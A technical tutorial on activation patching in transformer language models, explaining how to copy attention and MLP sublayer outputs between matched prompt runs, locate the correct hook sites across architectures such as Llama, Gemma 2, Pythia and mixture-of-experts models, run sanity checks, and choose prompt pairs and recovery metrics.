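# Patching attention and MLP outputs, block by block, to find which part of a transformer produces a behaviour

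## What attention and MLP outputs are, and what patching them measures

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a trained language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how far the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand. Most current language models are transformers, in which attention and MLP sublayers alternate through the body of the network. Researchers can copy the output of a whole attention or MLP sublayer to investigate, fairly coarsely, which kind of sublayer a behaviour depends on, at what depth in the network, and at which word of the prompt.

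### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text in different places. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for running patching experiments without code, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token has a starting vector, called its embedding. A stack of blocks, also called layers, then updates the vector at every token position. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

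The residual stream is the vector that runs through the blocks at one position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing itself; every sublayer reads from it and adds its result back. In a standard transformer, it is the only channel between components across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

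Patching relies on the fact that a sublayer affects the answer only through the vectors it adds to the residual stream. Replacing its vector at one position therefore replaces everything the sublayer did there.

### The block as two additions

Call the residual stream at one position x, as it stands when a block begins. The attention sublayer computes a vector a and adds it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then computes a vector m and adds that:

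state after attention = x + a

state after the MLP = x + a + m, where m = MLP(x + a)

The vector a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. The MLP computes m from x + a, so changing a will usually change m as well. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the two additions as separate equations, which shows their order. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts them on one line, so a reader could easily mistake a and m for independent terms. They are nearly independent in some models, such as GPT-J, which computes both from x in parallel, so a block's attention output is not an input to the same block's MLP.

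Real blocks also rescale the vector, a step called layer normalisation. In the original transformer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, this step came after each addition. Modern models normalise the copy that a sublayer reads and leave the stream itself alone, as Ferrando and colleagues note. The additions therefore remain plain additions, and for a model with L blocks the final state unrolls into one long sum:

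final state = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

The unembedding is linear, so if we ignore the final normalisation, each term in this sum contributes separately to each logit. But a sublayer's full effect on the answer usually differs from this direct contribution, because its output also changes what later sublayers compute.

### Why the split between attention and MLPs is informative

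An attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel. At a given position, each head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of their transformed states, and writes the result to the current position. A mask blocks later positions. The attention output a is the sum of all the heads' results.

Unlike attention, the MLP uses the state at only one position at a time. It expands that state (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), passes it through a non-linear function and projects it back to its original width. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the MLP processes each position "separately and identically".

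The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" have the same starting embedding at the last token, "in", if the two names fill the same number of tokens. An MLP at that position takes input only from that position, so the first difference between the two runs there must come from the tokens of the name through attention. MLPs at "in" can then process that difference. At the name itself, the difference is present from the start, so an MLP can process it without attention.

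A strong effect from attention outputs at "in" is consistent with the model moving information there from the name. A strong effect from MLP outputs at the name's last token is consistent with the model retrieving information about the landmark before sending it on. These are only interpretations. MLPs cannot move information between positions, but attention can do more than move it. A head transforms what it copies, and it can also attend to its own position. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads that attend mainly to the current token delete information from the residual stream. An important attention output is therefore weaker evidence that information moved between positions than an important MLP output is that information was processed at one position.

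### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

The landmark prompts come from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). The two prompts align token by token and differ only in the detail that changes the answer. The experiment runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher stores the internal values.
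2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and should answer "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the value with the stored one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that place as usual.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied value carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, in a form that the rest of the model could use. Lincroft and colleagues contrast this with methods that only read internal states. Intervening shows which information the model uses, while reading may also pick up plenty that the model represents but never uses.

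Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If, for example, it is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has raised it by 4 out of a gap of 8, a recovery of 0.5. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. This patch puts clean values into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising is the reverse, with corrupted values going into the clean run.

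Because the two prompts are so similar, completing them takes much of the same computation. In both cases, the model has to detect that the text is English and that a place name should come next. Sublayers that handle only those matters produce nearly the same output in both runs, so swapping their outputs changes almost nothing. This lets a researcher isolate the choice between Paris and Rome without first understanding the rest of the computation. It also means that a sublayer can be needed to complete the sentence and still score near zero.

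### Copying the whole stream or one sublayer's addition

The same three runs work for any internal value, and many studies patch the residual stream. A plot of those results looks much like a plot for sublayer patches but means something different. If Δ is the clean value minus the corrupted value at the same block and position, the three patches change the state at the end of the block as follows.

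| Value copied from the clean run | Change to the corrupted run's state after the block |
| --- | --- |
| Residual stream after the block | Δx + Δa + Δm |
| Attention output | Δa, plus any shift in the same block's MLP output |
| MLP output | Δm |

The residual patch includes Δx, the sum of every difference that the embedding and all earlier blocks have built up at that position. An MLP patch replaces only the MLP's output and leaves the Colosseum's x and a unchanged. An attention patch also replaces a single output, but it changes the input to the same block's MLP, which now runs on the Colosseum's x combined with the Eiffel Tower's a. Neither prompt would have produced that input.

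A residual patch copies everything accumulated in the stream up to that point, so it can give full recovery without showing what any particular block does. Copying the clean residual stream at the last position after the last block gives a recovery of exactly 1 for every model and matched pair, because the logits depend on nothing else. Copying the clean embeddings of the name tokens also gives 1, because it is equivalent to running the clean prompt. Patches between these extremes show where the distinguishing information is at each depth. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the state at "Tower" after layer 20 into the Colosseum prompt changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". That position therefore held enough information by layer 20 to determine the answer, but the patch doesn't show whether layer 20 or an earlier layer put it there, or whether attention or an MLP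 did.

The distinction matters when studies compare models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions. For most of these models, the interventions replaced a layer's full output. In SmolVLA, the code bypasses the usual layer wrapper, so the same interventions changed only what the MLP added to the stream. The paper therefore treats its full-output results as upper bounds on a layer's importance. Setting a layer's full output to zero also erases everything that earlier layers wrote, so a subsequent collapse in the model's performance is weak evidence about that layer.

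Patching the residual stream is a sensible way to find where information resides. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), for instance, uses residual patches to study how models reconcile competing cues about what a piece of code means. Attributing a behaviour to attention or to MLPs requires patching their outputs, a and m.

### Where the method comes from

The logic of patching predates transformers. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug for an illness gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the illness, so part of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin.

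Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this analysis to transformer language models, using gender bias as a case study. In their example, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, which gives the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and set one internal component to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is effectively a patch, though they did not call it that. A model can be run on both prompts, whereas a clinical trial can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. They tested single neurons and the weights that attention heads assign to positions, but did not patch whole sublayer outputs. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads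 matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

The term "direct effect" can mislead because its meaning varies. Vig and colleagues use it for the effect that bypasses the chosen component, so the result of a patch is by definition an indirect effect. Later patching work divides up the component's own effect and uses "direct" for the part that reaches the logits without passing through later sublayers. Ferrando and colleagues use the term in this second sense.

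In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to factual recall and called it causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, then restored clean values in the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs in turn, checking whether the right answer returned. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs had more effect than restoring attention outputs. A footnote describes attention as following the MLP, but the paper's equation for the block has the order given above, with *a* feeding into *m*.

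### What a patch leaves unexplained

Patching a sublayer's output helps locate a behaviour by testing whether what the sublayer adds at a given position carries the difference between the two prompts in a way that changes the answer. It does not show what the sublayer computes.

Suppose that copying one MLP output at "Tower" recovers half of the logit difference. The MLP may have converted a representation of the Eiffel Tower into one of Paris, or earlier blocks may have already produced the representation of Paris and this MLP strengthened it. Both mechanisms could give the same recovery, because the stored vector m also depends on what earlier blocks computed in the clean run, where the MLP's input already differed from its input in the run being patched. Telling the mechanisms apart requires other evidence, such as what the MLP's input contained or what its weights do to that input.

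In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a method to address this gap. They argue that a module that looks important under activation patching may only aggregate or amplify signals from upstream, while the capability itself resides in other weights. They therefore keep the prompt fixed and copy weights, rather than activations, from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. If a component's copied weights restore the internal signal for following an instruction, that component is a candidate for the signal's source. In their analysis, the candidates were in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and routed it onward.

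## Finding the two outputs in a model's code

To copy an attention or MLP output, a researcher needs to find the point in the program after the sublayer computes that vector and before the model adds it to the residual stream. This point is easy to find in many models, but in others the module with the obvious name returns a different vector. The wrong vector usually has the right shape, so the program runs without an error.

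### Hooks and hook sites

Most open language models run on PyTorch, a Python library in which a network is a tree of modules. A module is a piece of the network with its own weights, such as one attention sublayer. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls when a chosen module finishes. It receives the module's output and can save it or return a replacement. In outline, the two hooks that patching needs look like this:

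```
def save(module, inputs, output):
    vector = first_tensor(output)
    saved[module] = vector.detach().clone()

def overwrite(module, inputs, output):
    vector = first_tensor(output).clone()
    vector[:, pos] = saved[module][:, pos]
    return with_first_tensor(output, vector)
```

The researcher attaches `save` for the clean run, removes it, and attaches `overwrite` for the patched run. The two helper functions are needed because attention modules often return several values, with the output vector first, while MLP modules usually return only the vector. The call to `clone` copies the tensor so that later code that edits the original in place can't change the saved value.

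TransformerLens, a Python library for this kind of experiment, handles most of these details. Its third version can wrap more than 9,000 models from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a module that passes its input through unchanged, placed at a named position so that a researcher can attach functions there. `run_with_cache` saves values, and `run_with_hooks` runs the model once with temporary hooks and then removes them. A hook function can change the value by returning a replacement tensor or by editing the existing one in place. If it returns nothing and makes no in-place edit, the value stays the same.

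Four sites cover a standard block. The table below gives their traditional short names, their current names in TransformerLens and their equivalents in Llama's PyTorch code, where i is the block number. The current names follow the alias table in the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block` module.

| Short name | Vector | TransformerLens site | Llama in PyTorch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
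| `resid_pre` | x | `blocks.i.hook_in` | input of `model.layers.i` |
| `attn_out` | a | `blocks.i.attn.hook_out` | output of `self_attn` |
| `resid_mid` | x + a | `blocks.i.ln2.hook_in` | input of `post_attention_layernorm` |
| `mlp_out` | m | `blocks.i.mlp.hook_out` | output of `mlp` |

Module names vary between models. GPT-2 keeps its blocks under `transformer.h`, with sublayers `attn` and `mlp`. Pythia, a family of research models built on the GPT-NeoX design, keeps them under `gpt_neox.layers`, with sublayers `attention` and `mlp`. Printing a model shows its nested modules. *Activation Patching*, a tutorial notebook, prints Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 blocks. In each block, the attention module contains an output projection called `o_proj`, and the MLP module contains a projection called `down_proj`. Both projections return 2,048 numbers, the width of the residual stream.

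Older TransformerLens code uses names such as `blocks.5.hook_attn_out`, which the current version accepts after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode`. The documentation is not fully consistent about the new names. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the site of both `attn_out` and `resid_mid`, but it cannot be both, since `attn_out` is a and `resid_mid` is x + a. The alias table in the code puts `resid_mid` at the input of the second norm, which is where a standard block has x + a. Someone who relied on the documentation's listing would patch only what attention added, while believing they had patched the whole stream after attention. Both tensors have the same shape (prompts, positions, width), so the mistake would not raise an error.

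Patching `resid_mid` can also go wrong in ordinary PyTorch models. The block passes x + a through the second norm to the MLP, and also carries it directly to the next addition. A hook that replaces the norm's input doesn't change the x + a used in that addition, so it doesn't patch the residual stream. The hook can still safely read x + a.

Saved values also depend on which version of the weights produced them. The current TransformerLens wrapper keeps Hugging Face's weights by default. The older `HookedTransformer` class rewrites them on loading, for example by shifting each sublayer's output weights so that the vectors they add have a mean of zero. This changes the vectors but, in models with standard layer normalisation, not the predictions, because the normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. A researcher should therefore not save a vector from one version and patch it into the other.

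### The site must hold the vector that the model adds

The rule for choosing a site is that it must hold the exact vector that the model adds to the residual stream. The place to check is the block's `forward` function, which lists its operations in order. *transformer blocks*, a documentation page for a PyTorch implementation of GPT, shows the simplest case, which in outline is:

```
a = attn(norm1(x))
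x = x + a
m = mlp(norm2(x))
x = x + m
```

The output to save and replace is the term to the right of `x +`. Here, that term is what the `attn` or `mlp` module returns, so a hook on the module's output works. If the code changes the vector between the module and the addition, the hook has to go after that change. IBM's Granite models, for instance, multiply each sublayer's result by a constant before adding it.

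### Models that normalise a sublayer's output

Google's Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input. In MaxText, Google's code for training and running language models, a Gemma 2 block normalises the stream, runs attention, normalises the result and adds it to the stream, then does the same with the MLP. The attention output is therefore the result of the second norm, not the unnormalised vector that the attention module returns. MaxText has configuration flags that turn the norms after attention and the MLP on or off, so a reader has to check the model's settings as well as its code.

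The names in this code are misleading. The variable `attn_output` holds the normalised x + a that enters the MLP, which is not the attention output in any sense used here. Each `Gemma2DecoderLayer` contains two complete blocks, one whose attention covers a limited window of recent tokens and one whose attention covers the whole prompt, so counting instances of the class gives half the number of blocks.

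MaxText's code for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 defines the same optional norm for attention, and Gemma 3 applies it before the addition, as Gemma 2 does. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*, OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises after attention and after the MLP but not before them. The page calls this "post-norm", a term that also describes the original transformer. The difference between the two designs matters for patching because OLMo 2 normalises only the new term, so its stream remains a running total, whereas the original transformer normalised the sum after each addition.

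Hugging Face's code uses the module name `post_attention_layernorm` in all these families, but the module's role differs among them. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* maps the Llama module with this name to the norm before the MLP.

| Model | Input of `post_attention_layernorm` | Its output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | x + a | what the MLP reads |
| Gemma 2, OLMo 2 | the attention module's result | a |
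| Pythia | x | what the MLP reads |

A script that worked on Gemma 2 by hooking this module's output would also run on Llama, but it would patch the MLP's input and label it attention. TransformerLens handles such cases by letting each architecture's adapter redirect a name. The TransformerLens page on blocks gives the example of pointing `hook_attn_out` at the output of a norm that follows attention. OLMo 2 also needs a redirection for `resid_mid`, because its `ln2` comes after the MLP and takes the MLP's raw output as input.

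For a simple patch that replaces the whole vector, hooking Gemma 2's attention module has the same effect as hooking the norm after it. The norm's output at each position depends only on the vector it receives there, so if it receives the clean run's raw vector, it returns the clean run's a. Hooking the attention module can give wrong results when an experiment does something else with the vector. Normalising the average of several raw vectors does not give the average of the normalised ones. The raw vector's length is not the size of what the model adds, and multiplying the raw vector by the unembedding does not give the sublayer's direct contribution to the logits.

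### Parallel blocks

In GPT-J's parallel design, which GPT-NeoX shares, the MLP reads x instead of x + a:

state after the block = x + a + m, where m = MLP(x)

TransformerLens lists Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon models under the same design. The `attn_out` and `mlp_out` sites work as usual, but the library omits `resid_mid` for these models because the state x + a is never computed. A home-made script that read the input of Pythia's second norm as x + a would get x instead, with no sign of the mistake. In this design, a patch to a block's attention output also can't act through the same block's MLP, which affects how to separate direct from mediated effects.

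### Mixture-of-experts MLPs

Many recent models replace the single MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them, and the model adds up their results with weights that depend on the scores. Some designs also have a shared expert that processes every token. The MLP output here is the weighted sum plus any shared expert's contribution, because the model adds that combined vector to the stream, so the hook belongs on the module that contains the router and the experts. A hook on a single expert gets only the tokens that the router sent there, usually packed together from different positions, so position 5 in that tensor need not be position 5 in the prompt.

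Replacing the combined vector replaces both the router's choice and the experts' computation. If the clean and corrupted runs use different experts at a position, the patch inserts the output of the clean run's experts without rerunning the router. This is still a valid MLP patch, but you can't tell from the score how much of the effect came from the choice of experts and how much from what they computed.

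### Hybrid models and other kinds of attention

Some models use standard softmax attention in only a fraction of their blocks. In Qwen3.5, according to *The full transformer block*, every fourth block has softmax attention and the rest have Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. The 0.8-billion-parameter version has 24 blocks, 6 of them with softmax attention, and a search for modules named `self_attn` may find only those 6.

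The other 18 also add a vector to the residual stream and bring in information from earlier positions, so any complete list of what the blocks add has to include their outputs. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the function that sums the biases reaching a given layer likewise includes those from attention, linear-attention and state-space layers (another substitute for attention). Whether the 18 count as attention depends on the definition, which needs to be stated in any study's claim about "attention". It is safest to save the outputs under separate labels, since the two groups are easy to merge afterwards.

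Labels matter for a similar reason in GR00T N1.7, a model that controls robots. Its action module has 32 layers that alternate between self-attention, over its own states, and cross-attention, over information from the camera images and the written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the residual stream in this module and found that sensitivity to the instruction rose and fell periodically with depth, in step with the cross-attention layers. They treat the link to the architecture as a hypothesis, which an experiment could not test if it pooled both operations as "attention outputs".

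Changes inside the attention sublayer cause fewer problems. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress the inputs to attention, so TransformerLens cannot provide its usual sites for the separate query, key and value inputs. The `attn_out` site is unaffected, because the sublayer still ends by adding one vector per position.

### The whole attention output and the values of single heads

*Transformer Blocks*, a course text, uses z for the weighted sum that an attention head computes. The output projection, a matrix called W_O, then maps z into the residual stream. If z_h is the result of head h and W_O,h is the part of the matrix that belongs to that head, a standard sublayer computes

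a = z₁W_O,₁ + z₂W_O,₂ + … + z_HW_O,H

plus a constant term in some models. A patch at `attn_out` replaces this whole sum. A patch of one head's z changes only one term in it.

Library names can obscure whether a patch applies before or after the output projection. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) reproduces the library's patching code, in which the function for "the output of each Attention Head" overwrites z, before the output projection. The functions for whole sublayers use `attn_out` and `mlp_out`, as do the library's ready-made sweeps over layers and positions. In TransformerLens, z has an extra axis for the heads, so confusing it with `attn_out` tends to cause an error. The mistake is easier to miss in plain PyTorch. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the heads' z vectors placed end to end have 2,048 numbers, the same width as the residual stream, so the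 input and output of `o_proj` are the same size.

Replacing every head's z at a position has the same effect as replacing a, because the projection also works on one position at a time. But z is not in the coordinates of the residual stream, so it cannot be added to the other outputs. In Gemma 2, the norm after attention rescales the sum of all heads, so changing one head's z also changes the scale of every other head's contribution.

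### Three checks before the first experiment

Three tests catch most of these mistakes in a few runs of the model, with random features such as dropout switched off.

**Patching a run with its own values.** The researcher saves a and m while the model processes the corrupted prompt, then runs the same prompt again and overwrites each output with its saved value. The logits should match those from a run without hooks, apart from rounding. If they do not, the hook may be writing to the wrong position or layer, or a hook from an earlier experiment may still be active. In TransformerLens, temporary hooks added outside `run_with_hooks` stay in place until the user removes them. Matching logits are only weak evidence that the patch works, because a hook that never runs also changes nothing. This can happen when a program bypasses the module that carries the hook, much as SmolVLA's code bypasses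 the usual layer wrapper. The researcher can rule this out by writing zeros at the same site and checking that the logits change.

**Adding up the outputs.** The embedding plus every attention and MLP output should equal the final residual stream, taken before the final norm. The list of hidden states that Hugging Face models return is unsuitable for this comparison, because its last entry has usually passed through that norm already. TransformerLens has a function for splitting the stream into its parts, `decompose_resid`. It is also worth testing each block separately, by computing

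error = state after the block − state before it − a − m

An error in every block suggests that the model normalises or rescales the outputs after the hooks save them. An error in only some blocks suggests that the search missed a type of layer. If every block passes but the total is still wrong, the fault is probably in the embedding. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* shows separate sites for token and position embeddings, but no position site in models that use rotary embeddings, which encode position inside attention. Starting the sum from the first block's `resid_pre` avoids the problem. Small errors are normal in 16-bit arithmetic, so a researcher who sees one should repeat the test in 32-bit.

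The sum would be correct even if the attention and MLP labels were swapped. In a sequential block, you can confirm the labels by checking that `resid_mid` minus `resid_pre` equals `attn_out`.

One way to test the hooks is to run the model on the corrupted prompt and replace all attention and MLP outputs at the last position, in every block, with clean values. If the two landmark prompts align, the embedding at "in" is the same in both runs. Every other term in the sum now comes from the clean run, so the final state must equal the clean one and the recovery must be 1. A lower value means that the patch missed some contribution, that the saved values came from the wrong run, or that the prompts are misaligned, perhaps because of padding. If the prompts end in different tokens, the recovery can differ from 1 even if the hooks work, because the corrupted embedding is still in the sum.

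The second test is still needed, because hooks placed before Gemma 2's extra norms pass both this test and the first. They pass this one because the norms turn clean raw vectors into clean outputs. Only the sum in the second test shows that the saved vectors are not the ones the model adds.

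## Choosing matched prompts, a patching direction and a score

With working hooks, a researcher can copy an attention or MLP output from any run into any other. They must first choose a prompt to pair with the clean one, a direction for the patch and a score for the answer. Each choice can change which layers look important, even for the same model and task.

### Building a matched pair

In a good pair, the two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in one detail, and the model answers both correctly. Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers. One pair is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Both are ordinary prompts, so they used each in turn as the clean prompt.

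Equal length matters because the hooks copy values by position. If the clean name is one token shorter than the corrupted name, the vector saved at "is" is copied onto the last token of the corrupted name, and every later position is also off by one. A pair that aligns in one model may not align in another. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) patches models that read both images and text, using pairs such as "Should I stop?" and "Should I go?" about the same picture. It checks whether each pair is eligible separately for each model.

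*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding the components involved in a task, can build some pairs automatically by replacing a named entity with another of the same type, or one single-token word with another. It discards pairs whose token counts differ. An automatic swap changes the correct answer, but the model may not give the new one, so the researcher still has to check by running the model on both prompts.

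Some experiments have to use texts of different lengths. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, copies saved values only up to the length of the shorter prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score responses, does the same with a preferred and a rejected response. This prevents a crash, but wherever the two texts diverge, the patch puts a value computed at one token onto an unrelated one, so the result is poor evidence about any particular token.

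The two answers also need to begin with different tokens, because otherwise the logit difference between their first tokens is zero in every run. The next token might not be an answer, since "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" could both continue with "the". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) deals with this by adding the same list of permitted answers to both prompts.

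The clean and corrupted runs can differ even when the model gets the clean prompt wrong. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), the clean prompt gives a coding agent the right location in a program, and the corrupted prompt gives a wrong location of equal token length. The score compares the logits of the two locations at the first token where they differ. The researchers decided in advance to require a gap of more than one logit between the runs, and three Qwen3 models had such a gap on 88–95% of eligible tasks. But on the clean prompt, the 1.7-billion-parameter model preferred the right location on only 72% of tasks, against 99.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A clean logit difference of −1 and a corrupted one of −3 would pass the gap test even though the model prefers the wrong location on both prompts.

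Researchers usually drop pairs the model gets wrong. In their arithmetic experiments, for example, Zhang and Nanda discarded prompts where the model's top-ranked token was incorrect. The results then apply only to prompts the model can answer, and filtering may leave a weaker model with an easier set than a stronger one. A fair comparison between models would use the pairs both get right.

### The changed detail sets the question

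The components a patch can reveal depend on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Pairing it with its Italian version would instead locate the parts that deal with language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" tests how the model selects which fact about the landmark to recall.

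Indirect object identification, a standard test, shows how much this can matter. The model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the answer, and four "S-inhibition" heads, which largely determine which name the name movers copy. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt in two ways and looked for attention heads with unusually large effects on the logit difference.

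| Change to the prompt | Name movers found | S-inhibition heads found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| First "John" and "Mary" become two random names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

Both results are valid. With the first change, both names are still available to copy but the model has to choose the other one, so the patches mostly identify heads that influence the choice. The second change replaces the names, so the patches identify the heads that copy them. Testing only one of these pairs would miss most of the heads in one group.

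The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice questions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of prompt pair, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content. A component could track the content of the correct option without tracking its letter, and a single kind of pair might not show which of the two it tracks.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring a model, because these show what each component tracks. To test a complete explanation of a behaviour, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the explanation mentions. Comparing several methods also requires fixed prompt pairs, so the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) assigns each prompt one partner.

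### Random noise instead of a second prompt

Finding a good partner for every prompt takes work. Meng and colleagues avoided this in their causal tracing experiments by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The method needs only one prompt, so the token positions always line up. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how models judge sources, uses this noise level and averages over ten random draws.

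Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on their 145 pairs, using GPT-2 XL. At each layer, they restored the clean MLP outputs of a window of five adjacent layers at the subject's last token, so each value measures the joint effect of the whole window. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. This was true for both probability and logit difference, and across window sizes the noise peak was 2 to 5 times higher. When they patched one MLP at a time, neither method gave a strong peak in the middle layers.

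The noise results support the idea that factual recall in GPT-2 XL depends on a narrow band of MLPs much more strongly than the replacement results do. This may be partly because the two corruptions remove different information. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the subject is still clearly a landmark, but strong noise may hide that too. An MLP that restores only the general category could then score well under noise and near zero under replacement.

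Zhang and Nanda suspected that another cause was noise disrupting the model's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike anything in its training. They looked for signs of this in the names task, on GPT-2 small. In clean runs, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, so the attention went mainly to "John". Noise on the same token split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

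They then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads. Under replacement, the name movers' attention returned nearly to normal and recovery was 1.04, while under noise the attention stayed abnormal and recovery was only 0.49. An early head that helps with the task appeared to harm performance under noise, probably because it reads the noisy embeddings directly. This is good evidence that noise can disrupt a mechanism as well as remove information. But it comes from attention heads in a small model, so it doesn't show that the same disruption produced the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the noise peak is an illusion.

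Replacing tokens can give a sharper peak than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-J on addition, subtraction and multiplication, patching single MLP outputs at the last token of the prompt. Each prompt contained two solved examples and a third problem to complete. They either added noise to the two numbers in the third problem or replaced them with other random numbers. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed, so no simple correction could convert noise results into replacement results.

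More recent work has found other problems with noise. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), noise produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters and fragments of code, in 6 of 10 test cases. The researchers repeated their main measurements with neutral words instead of noise, and their conclusions about the model's structure held. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a worse case in a physics classifier. At every noise level, the model assigned high confidence to the same class. This reversed the sign of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so recovery scores under noise could not be compared with those under realistic replacements.

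Noise can also be too weak. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model may still answer correctly at a noise level only slightly below the usual one, so a patch has nothing to restore. Noise is still useful when no suitable partner prompt exists, but a researcher should read some of the model's outputs at the chosen level before patching.

### Scoring the answer

Suppose that the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +0.5 in the patched run. The recovery is

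(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5

The same patch gets a different score if the researcher measures the probability of the right answer or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the clean run's distribution over next tokens, P_clean, with the distribution P from another run:

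KL = sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P(t))

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The table shows all three scores for a simplified model whose vocabulary contains only the right and the wrong answer.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
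| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.84 | 0.31 | 0.83 |

Every row uses the same patch, so a recovery of 0.5 on one measure and 0.8 on another doesn't necessarily mean that two layers differ.

Logit difference suits patching because each sublayer's output contributes to it separately, apart from the final normalisation. The effect of the same output on probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that makes names or cities more likely in general.

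The choice of score can change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda patched five-layer windows of MLP outputs at every position and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the two scores disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

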